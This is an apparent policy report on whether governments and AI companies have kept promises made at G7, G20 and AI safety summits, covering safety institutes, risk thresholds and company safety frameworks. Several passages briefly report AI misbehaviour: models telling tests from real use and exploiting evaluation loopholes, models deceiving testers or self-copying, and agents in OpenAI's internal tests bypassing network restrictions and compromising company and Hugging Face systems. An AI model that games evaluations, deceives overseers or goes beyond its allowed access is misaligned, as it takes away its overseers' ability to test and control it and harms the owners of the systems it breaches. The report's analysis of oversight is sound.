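Kirton's G20 paper lists factors associated with higher compliance scores. For climate promises, these include short deadlines, meetings of the responsible ministers and a reference to the main international organisation in the field. Ministerial meetings also appear to help on employment, the environment and infrastructure. On gender equality, compliance was higher when members promised to monitor themselves.

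The evidence for these findings is fairly weak. The manual lists more than 20 features of a promise that might affect compliance, while most G20 subjects have fewer than 35 assessed promises. When researchers test that many features on so few cases, some will seem to matter by chance. Governments are also more likely to accept a deadline or send a minister to a meeting when they already care about the subject, so the deadline may be a sign of commitment instead of its cause.

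Institutions may have only a small effect on compliance. Kirton matched each of six subjects with a central organisation, such as employment with the International Labour Organization. Compliance on those subjects averaged 74%, compared with 71% overall. Compliance on trade was only 67%, even though trade has one of the strongest organisations, the World Trade Organization.

Kirton also considers whether a summit should concentrate on fewer promises. On balance, he finds higher compliance on subjects with more promises, with development as the main exception. A host should be careful with this result. G20 leaders have made 530 promises on macroeconomic policy because it is the forum's central purpose, and finance ministries have worked on it together since before the first leaders' summit. Adding a hundred sentences on AI to a declaration would not create that shared purpose or history of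 cooperation.

Still, deadlines and follow-up meetings are sensible even if their measured effect is uncertain. They give officials a reason to act by a certain date and help outsiders notice if nothing has happened. They have little downside for a host, provided governments will still endorse the text.

### Would binding treaties do better?

Governments could sign treaties instead, but they now make fewer of them on shared global problems. The Open Government Partnership (2023), an international body that works through pledges, notes that the UN is the depository of 560 treaties, most of them from before 1990.

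*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on whether treaties work. Hoffman wrote in an article for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis to estimate an overall effect.

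Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments intended, but those on environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security issues mostly did not. In a later brief for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman argue that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties outside trade and finance more effective.

This does not show that non-binding promises work better. Hoffman and colleagues compared treaties' effects with the treaties' aims, not with the effects of declarations. They also assessed effectiveness, which is a harder test than the compliance that the Toronto groups measure. Their review can cover only treaties that researchers have studied quantitatively, and a study that compares members with non-members may miss a treaty's effect if the non-members copied its rules.

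Trade treaties were among the few treaties that worked, while non-binding G20 promises on trade have below-average compliance. This may be because trade treaties often allow retaliation and summit communiqués do not. If so, making an AI text legally binding would achieve little unless the text also gave governments a way to respond to a breach.

The Paris climate agreement is a useful test of a mixed design, because it legally requires countries to submit pledges but lets them choose what to pledge. Even with that binding requirement, only 13 of the 195 parties met the UN's February 2025 deadline for new pledges, though many more submitted theirs later that year.

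As of November 2025, governments had also not yet adopted all the policies needed to keep their national pledges. The UN Environment Programme estimated that month that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully kept their pledges. The United States, for example, had cut its emissions to only about 20% below the 2005 level by 2024, with a year left to reach its target of 26–28%.

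The pledges may still have done some good. When governments adopted the agreement in 2015, the same UN agency projected 3–3.5°C of warming. But solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper since then, which would have reduced emissions somewhat even without an agreement.

*G7 France* reports an average score of 74% for the G7's climate promises, based on 103 of them. A government can earn credit by launching a programme or increasing a budget within a year, and still miss its emissions target a decade later. Similarly, a government that promised safer AI at a summit might get full marks for opening a testing institute, whether or not the institute ever prevented an accident.

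### Why high scores may say little about a summit's influence

Governments often promise what they already plan to do, so a shallow agreement can still have high compliance. At Kananaskis, the leaders said they were determined to strengthen border management, and all eight members received full marks. Several had been tightening their borders for domestic reasons since long before the summit. Under the manual, a government can also get full marks for some things it did before a summit. If leaders promise to ratify a treaty, for example, a country that ratified it years earlier gets +1 as long as it does not withdraw.

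This rule makes sense if the aim is to see who meets a standard, since it would be unfair to fail the first country that acted. But the rule makes the score a poor measure of how much the summit changed what countries did.

Vague promises are also easier to keep, or at least to score as kept. An analyst can find some support for small companies that use AI in almost any rich country's budget. By contrast, the lowest score from Kananaskis, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with criteria for minimum standards. No member received full marks for it. An unfinished roadmap is much easier to notice than investment that has not been "sustained". But one comparison cannot prove that vagueness raises scores, and members may simply have disagreed about minerals.

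Kirton tried to adjust for ambition in a March 2026 addition to the manual. He treated promises to do more as ambitious and promises to continue as unambitious, judging mainly by the verb. In the interim results for Kananaskis, the ambitious promises averaged 78%. The unambitious ones averaged about 70%, which the manual halves to 35% as a penalty.

Ambitious promises thus scored slightly higher, but this is weak evidence against the idea that governments keep mainly easy ones, because ambition was judged by the verb, which is a crude guide to difficulty. "Promote" counts as ambitious, although a government can promote something with a speech. "Develop a roadmap" counts as unambitious, so the mineral roadmap would fall into the easy group despite having the worst score. A better measure would compare each promise with the government's existing plans, but this would require much more research.

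Finally, governments may act after a summit for reasons unrelated to it. The manual does not require strict proof that the summit caused the action, and it warns that governments often make the same promise in several places, including domestic speeches and other international forums. To test whether a G7 promise led to a new AI programme, a researcher could look for cabinet papers that mention the promise, or check whether ministers had budgeted for the programme before the summit. The researcher could also compare G7 members with similar countries outside the group, such as Australia and South Korea. If all of them started similar programmes in the same year, the summit probably made little difference.

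The scores can also understate what a summit achieved. Some policies take more than a year to carry out, and a government that publishes little may get −1 because analysts could not find what it did. Leaders may also settle a dispute in private or make a new idea respectable without writing a promise that can be scored. These omissions do not justify assuming that every summit had hidden benefits.

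### Which results apply to AI summits?

The G7 and G20 averages are a poor basis for predicting compliance with AI summit texts. G7 members know they will face largely the same governments the next year, and their ministers and officials meet in between. The endorsers of AI summit texts change every time, and many may never meet again in the same format. That could reduce compliance, but the AI texts' vaguer wording could raise the scores, so it is unclear whether an estimate based on the averages should be adjusted up or down.

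The scoring method is easier to apply to AI summits than the averages, although it takes a lot of work. The full Rio report covers 13 promises by 21 members in 1,554 pages, or 74 pages per member. At that rate, a report on 13 promises by the 91 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration would exceed 6,700 pages, so researchers would have to choose a few promises and a sample of countries. They should also record missing evidence separately from failure, because many smaller governments publish little about their AI policies.

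An analyst would also have trouble finding enough promises to score. The New Delhi declaration relies on "take note" and "recognize", and the manual excludes "note" and "recognize the importance" from its list of phrases that normally create a commitment. The Toronto coders are not always so strict, since the Rio sample includes a sentence in which leaders "recognize the need" for deep emission cuts. But to score such sentences, an analyst must decide what action the governments implied, and the governments could reasonably object that they never promised it.

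The American result from Rio is probably relevant to any summit, because a non-binding promise does little to constrain a new government that dislikes it. A host could ask each government to name an official or institution responsible for the work, which might give it some support beyond one leader's term. Even then, a new government could close the institution or change its task.

A closer model for the AI summits may be the Anti-Corruption Summit that Britain held in London in May 2016, which, like them, had no stable membership or established scoring system. According to the Anti-Corruption Portal's *Transparency International systematized the results of the Anti-Corruption Summit*, representatives of 43 countries attended and made about 600 commitments. The campaign group Transparency International compiled the commitments and later tracked their progress. In 2019, Transparency International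 UK complained that some commitments had stayed "active" but not "complete" for long periods. It could do so because individual governments had listed concrete actions. An outside group could track progress after an AI summit in the same way, but only if the host persuaded each government to write down what it would do.

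## Have governments done what the AI summit declarations said?

The main AI summit texts contain 27 promises of action: 16 from Seoul, six from Bletchley, three from Paris and two from New Delhi. This total includes every passage in which governments resolve, plan, intend or commit to do something, state a shared ambition to do it, or write that it will happen. Including "we aim" and "we seek" would add several more, nearly all vague.

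An outsider could test only 13 of the 27 commitments. Governments have delivered six of these, partly delivered six and failed to deliver one. Hardly any evidence could show that a government had broken the other 14. In Seoul, for example, ministers committed to "supporting and promoting advancements in AI technologies", which most governments do anyway. The Bletchley text contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, so a government that did little could argue that doing more would not have been appropriate.

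None of the 27 promises includes a sum of money, and only one has a deadline.

### The main promises

Much of the evidence comes from the people who did the promised work. It includes the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). These sources are reliable on whether a report or network exists, but less reliable on how much good it has done. In the table, "delivered" means only that the promised thing exists or happened.

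| Promise | Who must act | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks | All endorsers | Delivered | Bengio and colleagues have published two full editions of an international report |
| Bletchley: build risk-based policies, testing tools and public expertise | Each endorser at home | Partly delivered | Most risk management is still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues |
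| Bletchley: support an inclusive network for research on frontier AI safety | All endorsers | Partly delivered | The AI Security Institute lists ten members, without China, India or Brazil |
| Bletchley: sustain an inclusive global dialogue | All endorsers | Delivered | The summits continued, and the UN convened all 193 members in July 2026, as Tanner and colleagues record |
| Seoul leaders: develop an international network for the science of AI safety | "Key partners" | Delivered | The network dates from 2024, according to the AI Security Institute |
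| Seoul ministers: share best practices and test data, and work on testing guidelines | Safety institutes and similar bodies | Partly delivered | The AI Security Institute announced a first guidance document in July 2026; how much data members share is unclear |
| Seoul ministers: advance further reports on AI risk | All endorsers | Delivered | Bengio and colleagues published the latest in February 2026 |
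| Seoul ministers: identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit | Ministers, with companies, researchers and civil society | Not delivered | The Paris statement, on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, contains no thresholds |
| Seoul ministers: promote AI education | All endorsers | Untestable | The text published by the Australian Government has no amount or date |
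| Paris: start a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | UN members | Delivered | Both began work by July 2026, as Tanner and colleagues record |
| Paris: support public-interest AI through a new initiative | "Founding members" | Partly delivered | The statement on the Prime Minister of Canada's website records the launch, but results are unclear |
| Paris: keep addressing risks to information integrity | All endorsers | Untestable | The same statement has no measure or date |
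| New Delhi: work to foster a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity | All endorsers | Untestable | The AI Impact Summit text has no measure or date |

The table omits three testable promises from an annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration. Leaders planned to make their testing methods more compatible, use shared assessments to guide policy, and coordinate their work. The first promise counts as delivered because the guidance document was a step in that direction. The other two count as partly delivered.

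Some verdicts would be less favorable if they counted only results that the summit caused. For example, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the best-known risk-based policy, two and a half years before the Bletchley summit.

### The International AI Safety Report

On 2 November 2023, the day after the Bletchley Declaration appeared, governments at the summit agreed to support a scientific report that Britain had proposed. This agreement was much more specific than the declaration. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) named Yoshua Bengio as chair and committed Britain to providing the secretariat. Governments would send representatives to an advisory panel. The scientific report would summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations and be published before the next summit. Mexico supported the plan although it is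 not among the countries listed in the declaration.

Bengio's team published an interim edition of its report in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025 and a second full edition in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. Between the two full editions it also wrote two shorter updates, the second of which covers safeguards and risk management (Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025)).

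The report has lost one important supporter. The UK government listed the United States among the 30 countries that nominated experts for the first full edition, but it is not among the 29 countries on the 2026 panel. Bengio confirmed that American officials gave feedback on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. It is unclear whether they disliked its content or were withdrawing from international projects. China, which endorsed neither Seoul text, did nominate a panel member.

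The second edition is also narrower than the first. It covers only risks from the most capable systems and leaves out earlier subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The narrower scope was meant to complement the UN's new scientific panel, which covers a wider range of subjects.

Governments' support for the report is easier to show than their use of it. The Australian government publishes it on an official website and names the country's panel member. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. Vaishnaw called safety and security "critical priorities" and described global risk management frameworks as "still immature". That same month, his government published a summit declaration that did not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Unlike his foreword, the declaration needed the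 support of 88 other countries.

None of this shows that a government changed a law or budget because of the report. Better evidence would be a testing rule whose drafters cited the report as a reason, or an official's explanation of what the government would have done without it.

Governments would probably have received a report like this without Bletchley, but later. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. That was more than two years after Bengio's interim edition. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the earlier work may have made its task easier.

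The report still depends heavily on Britain. In January 2025 the UK government agreed to keep providing the secretariat until governments found "a suitable long-term international home". A year later, nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the second edition worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. A British government that lost interest could therefore badly damage the report.

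### The safety institutes lose the word "safety"

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. It usually cannot stop a company from releasing a model. After the Bletchley summit, a minister told the UK Parliament that Britain's new institute would work with other countries to build the public sector's ability to test models and study their risks. By the Seoul summit six months later, the United States, Japan and Singapore had their own institutes, according to the UK government at the time.

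More AI safety institutes followed. The online encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence safety institute* dates the EU's AI Office to May 2024 and Canada's institute, which has a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, to November 2024. France created its institute on 31 January 2025, ten days before it hosted the Paris summit.

The timing suggests that summits encouraged governments to set up institutes sooner, since a new institute gives a minister something to announce. But some of these bodies would probably have existed anyway. Britain already had an AI taskforce before Bletchley, and the European Commission needed an office to enforce the AI Act.

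The summits did more to bring about the international network. In Seoul, leaders stated their "shared ambition" to create one, and it began in November 2024. Its ten members are the EU, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same group endorsed the Seoul leaders' declaration, except that Kenya was added and Germany and Italy do not have separate seats. The network is therefore much less inclusive than the one that 28 countries and the EU promised to support at Bletchley.

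The purpose of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has also changed. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The department described the new name as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, while MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety". The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their names that year.

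The new name matters less if members keep doing the same tests. Both a safety institute and a measurement network can use a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. But a network that only develops methods does not have to decide what result is too dangerous, or what should happen to a model that produces it.

The American government also gives its participation a national purpose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American institute, hosted the San Diego meeting. Its parent agency, NIST, reported a preliminary consensus on automated tests that matched many of CAISI's own efforts. NIST says this international work aims, among other things, to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

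The network's clearest product so far is the guidance document on evaluation that it completed in July 2026. Members met in Seoul that month alongside a major machine-learning conference, compared testing tools and discussed the difficulty of evaluating AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Ministers meeting in Seoul 26 months earlier had first planned to work on testing guidelines.

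This work has become more urgent. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. If ten institutes use the same flawed test, they could all miss the same danger.

The American government could see more AI models before release while CAISI, the institute it announced at Bletchley, has less say over them. CAISI has arranged tests with five large developers since 2024. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Tanner and colleagues report that the order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave NIST only a consultative role. It was unclear whether the new arrangement would connect to CAISI's testing.

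### The missing risk thresholds

A threshold is the point at which a risk becomes too severe to accept without further safeguards. With shared thresholds, governments would agree on that point, so a model considered too dangerous to release in one country would also be considered too dangerous in another.

The Seoul ministers promised less than this. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. Even if they had fully succeeded, governments could have rejected the proposals.

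The UK government made this sound firmer than it was in the ministers' own text, where the relevant verb was "plan". Its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks" and listed thresholds as the first subject.

The ministers did make a start by describing two kinds of dangerous ability a model might have. It might give meaningful help to non-state groups that wanted chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers did not settle how much help would count as meaningful, or how often a model could deceive its testers before they considered it too dangerous.

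Nine months later, the Paris statement contained neither a threshold nor a plan to agree on one. Officials may technically have kept the promise by exchanging proposals privately, but any such proposals had no visible effect on the next summit.

One likely reason is the change of host. Britain and South Korea had supported the promise but did not control the Paris agenda, and France was more interested in investment, public-interest projects and the environment. The Seoul text also left open which ministry or institute would write a first draft. The subject was difficult even for governments that cared about it, because it required turning uncertain test results into a limit that might apply to their own companies.

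Governments did not set the existing thresholds together. The EU has its own legal threshold based on computation, and some companies have written thresholds into their safety policies.

### From announced money to useful projects in Paris

The UN's work is the most visible success among the Paris promises. Its scientific panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions.

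The Paris summit deserves little credit for this, because UN members had already promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The Paris participants only "reaffirmed their commitment". The United States and Britain did not endorse the Paris statement, but the UN still went ahead with both bodies, and a White House adviser spoke at the dialogue.

The panel has a three-year mandate, and the dialogue is currently authorized to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Its participants will have to show that this second meeting achieved something if they want a third.

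The Paris projects that need money are harder to judge. The public-interest AI platform was meant to support open data, training, computing power and technical help. The best-known project connected with it is Current AI, a partnership that announced about $400 million in initial commitments in February 2025 and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

The $400 million is the amount pledged. After announcing a pledge, a donor signs an agreement and transfers the money, perhaps over several years. The organisation then awards grants, which the recipients spend. It is unclear how much Current AI has since received or paid out, so the $400 million cannot be counted as spending. A list of grants with dates and amounts would show how much it has paid out and how much of that went to poorer countries.

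France also launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI with two UN agencies. The French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) counted 91 partners, including 37 technology companies but only ten countries. The coalition's stated purpose was dialogue and joint projects, so the number of partners is not evidence that AI uses less energy.

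An observatory on AI's energy use had a clearer task and an established organisation behind it. The Paris statement welcomed the idea, and the International Energy Agency announced the observatory two months later. The agency already collected energy data for governments, and might well have started tracking data centres without a summit. The statement only recognised a need for a network of observatories on AI and jobs, and named no organisation to run it.

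### The New Delhi projects

As of December 2026, it is too early to expect much from the New Delhi projects, but governments could already have made them easier to track. The summit text gives none of the four main projects below an organisation to run it, a budget or a date for a first report.

| Project | What the text describes | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | A framework for wider access to basic AI resources | A country gains cheaper computing power or data because of it |
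| Trusted AI Commons | A collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices | Developers or regulators outside the host country use the tools |
| Global AI Impact Commons | A platform for copying successful uses of AI | A hospital, school or farm service adopts a project from another region |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | A way for scientific institutions to pool research capacity | Researchers in one country use another's facilities |

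The projects were probably at different stages when governments endorsed the declaration. The text mentions the Charter as an existing framework, but only recognises "the development of" the Trusted AI Commons. It is unclear how far any of the projects had moved from a document or website to regular use by late 2026. The endorsers only took note of the projects or recognised them, so they would not have broken a promise even if all four had closed.

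Karthik Nachiappan, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, warned in *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (2026) that AI summits often produce ambitious pledges with "uneven follow-through". He described the summit's declaration as still unfinished and recommended that India include a timetable for carrying it out. The published declaration has none.

India's domestic plans are far more concrete. Nachiappan reports that the government's IndiaAI Mission was adding about 20,000 graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing, to an existing 38,000. An auditor could count the chips and ask who uses them. The Charter applies a similar idea to the rest of the world, but the declaration's description of it includes no comparable number.

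Nachiappan also lists more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment pledges and a project by India, Italy and Kenya to spread AI in Africa. These could matter more than the declaration, but they came from companies or small groups of governments, so their success would not show that the 91 endorsers had acted together.

### Owners, budgets and deadlines

The contrast between the International AI Safety Report and the Seoul thresholds suggests that assigning people to the work helps governments keep a promise. Both concerned severe risks from advanced AI, and both had to be ready before the next summit. The report had a chair and paid staff, but nobody had the specific job of drafting the thresholds. The thresholds had the only deadline among the 27 promises and were the only clear failure.

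Two statements with dates came true, though neither counts as a promise under the rule used here. At Bletchley, governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and in Seoul, ministers looked forward to the full safety report before the Paris summit. By the time these statements were made, South Korea had already agreed to host the 2024 meeting, and Bengio's team was already writing the report.

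National institutes also had a parent body, usually a ministry, and at least some had a budget. The network had no treaty or large staff, but its members could send people they already employed. This may help explain why it survived the change of government in the United States in January 2025. The New Delhi projects will need similar support to continue after India's role as host ends.

There are so few cases that the pattern may be misleading. A budget or a deadline may be a sign of support rather than the reason for success. Britain wanted a scientific report enough to pay for its secretariat. If an unwilling government had been given the job of drafting thresholds, it might only have produced a late and empty document.

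### Contacts and shared knowledge

Defenders of summits argue that much of their value lies outside the promises governments make. Officials meet people they can call later, and scientists from different countries learn which dangers others take seriously. A minister may also get a better idea of what to ask a company.

The institutes' network is some evidence for this view. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI and declined to back the 2026 safety report, but CAISI still hosted the other members in December 2025. The network's specialists have evidently found enough common work to keep meeting, even when their governments disagree about the purpose of that work.

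Participants in New Delhi also noticed more interest in cooperation. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, described a stronger emphasis on shared tools than she had expected, almost a return to the discussions at Bletchley. At a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, most attendees talked about sharing resources and expertise. These accounts are useful evidence of the mood, but people who travel to an international conference are likely to favour cooperation, and they can talk about shared tools without committing to anything.

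In July 2026, specialists at a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw growing agreement about AI's risks across international meetings. They partly credited the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report, which both cover threats to jobs, biological security and personal autonomy. But Bengio helped lead both reports, so their similarity is weaker evidence of agreement than similar reports from two separate groups would be.

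Agreement about risks has not yet produced similar policies. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed some of its rules for high-risk systems, while the United States chose voluntary access to new models. Governments may know more than they did in 2023 and still disagree about what to do.

Stronger evidence would be a case in which a contact made through the summits changed a decision. For example, one institute might have warned another about a model's dangerous ability before its release, or saved it months of work by sharing a test. Officials would often keep such exchanges secret, so the lack of public examples does not prove that they never happen. The network could publish how many tests its members have shared and how often they have warned one another, without naming the models or companies.

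## Have companies kept the pledges they made at AI summits?

Companies own most of the advanced models that governments discuss at summits, so hosts also ask companies for promises. A company can agree to publish a particular document by a set date without waiting for a vote in parliament or for rival governments to accept the wording. The host can then announce something specific alongside a general declaration. The company gets good publicity and perhaps some influence over later rules, and it may hope that a voluntary promise will make a law seem unnecessary.

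Company pledges can also include developers whose governments did not endorse a summit's declarations. China endorsed neither of the government texts from the Seoul summit in May 2024, but the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai signed the companies' pledge there.

At the first summit, at Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Nearly six months later, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Such testing has since become more common. Anthropic, for example, lists the British and American institutes among the outside bodies that have tested its models.

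### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The last additions to the UK government's official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), date from 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

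The table summarises the main promises, using the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Promise | What the company can decide |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit | How detailed the framework is |
| Set thresholds above which a severe risk would be "intolerable" | Where the thresholds lie, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
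| Not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | How to measure the risks and whether the safeguards are good enough |
| Report publicly on how it carries out the commitments | Whether some details are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
| Explain any change of approach, with reasons | When and in what form |

The companies promised much more than the governments did that week. Ministers in Seoul only planned to work towards proposals for shared thresholds, while each company agreed to set its own thresholds and to stop work in an extreme case.

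The promise to stop is also the hardest to check. If a company sets its threshold at giving a novice major help with making a biological weapon, the same company designs the test, decides what counts as major help, and judges whether a filter on the model's answers reduces the danger enough. An outsider could prove a breach only if the company published a result above its threshold and went ahead anyway.

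### Who met the Paris deadline

In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, and the other two came from Magic and Nvidia, which had joined later. The ten appear to have met the deadline of 10 February, although xAI's framework was only a draft.

Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices.

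The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, set a stricter test by asking whether each of the original sixteen signatories had publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It concluded that ten had not, including some of the ten signatories that had published a framework. Meta and xAI were among those that fell short, although both had published documents. Six organisations got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−.

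The number of frameworks has hardly changed since. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the same six signatories had no framework, and that Alibaba and DeepSeek, two important Chinese developers, had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still found only twelve developers with a public framework in September 2026.

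### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard.

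The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately ambitious. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better without developing new practices.

The frameworks were weak on the subjects that made the Seoul pledge unusual. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable limit. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowered its standards, others could follow.

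These scores are based on documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

OpenAI had the second-highest score for its framework, but the framework evidently did not guarantee control of its models. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Seoul signatories did not promise that there would be no accidents, so the incident alone does not prove that OpenAI broke its pledge.

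Companies also revise their frameworks. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and checked whether a reader could learn what had changed from the company's own account of the revision alone. For 64% of the significant changes, the account did not identify both the commitment and the direction of the change. For 30%, it did not even mention the general subject.

Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and only Zhu checked it, so another team might reach somewhat different figures. Some of the changes that weakened commitments may be sensible corrections, but the signatories promised to explain changes of approach, and most have done so only partly.

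### Disputes over Google, xAI and Anthropic

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. About three weeks later, it published a model card, which summarizes the model's abilities and safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. It had said earlier that the first release was experimental and that the model card would follow when the model became generally available.

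The signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations but set no date, so a three-week delay does not clearly break the pledge. However, people outside Google were already using the model without the information the pledge was meant to give them. A promise to publish the report on the day of release would have left little to argue about.

The evidence against xAI is stronger. In its draft framework, xAI promised a final version within three months, but took about six. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. It published a card in August. The final framework, published that month, left out specific thresholds that had been in the draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft thresholds in tests of its hacking ability. Zhu later found no public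 explanation for any of xAI's four revisions, which seems to conflict with the promise to give reasons.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to unilaterally pause development is harder to judge. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. When it removed this commitment in version 3.0, Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. It kept some of the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and it now publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with review by outside experts.

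The Seoul promise to stop contains no exception for what competitors do, but the same text lets companies change their approach if they explain why. Anthropic also published a marked-up copy of its new policy, which Zhu considers the clearest way to show changes. The company has weakened its own promise, but it would break the Seoul one only if it went ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions of the policy.

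In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the whole industry must slow its progress. His argument resembles the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister saw in military AI. Amodei also promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company's systems, according to *Who Can Say No?*. Outsiders can judge Anthropic on access sooner than on a slowdown, because access does not depend on what rivals do.

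### Other kinds of company pledge

The G7 created a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through the Hiroshima Process, which Japan led. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. Participants answer the same questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Their reports are easier to compare than the Seoul frameworks, which each company designed for itself, but the OECD does not verify them.

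The two sets of promises also overlap. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic counts many of the same activities, such as testing and publishing reports, towards both the Hiroshima code and the Seoul pledge. A company that signs a second pledge may therefore add little to what it had already promised.

India chose different subjects for the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments in February 2026. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine signatories: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, which governments could use to study jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. They also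 promised to improve how they test models in different languages and cultural settings.

The usage promise required little change from at least one signatory, Anthropic. The company had been publishing research of this kind since February 2025, a year before the summit, and had produced six editions by July 2026. It can therefore show that it kept the promise, but not that the summit led it to do so.

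The language promise may require more new work. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise clear, although non-binding, and credits it to years of research and campaigning. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that companies can choose their own tools and methods. Companies could therefore say they had kept the promise whether they tested a few widely spoken languages or dozens.

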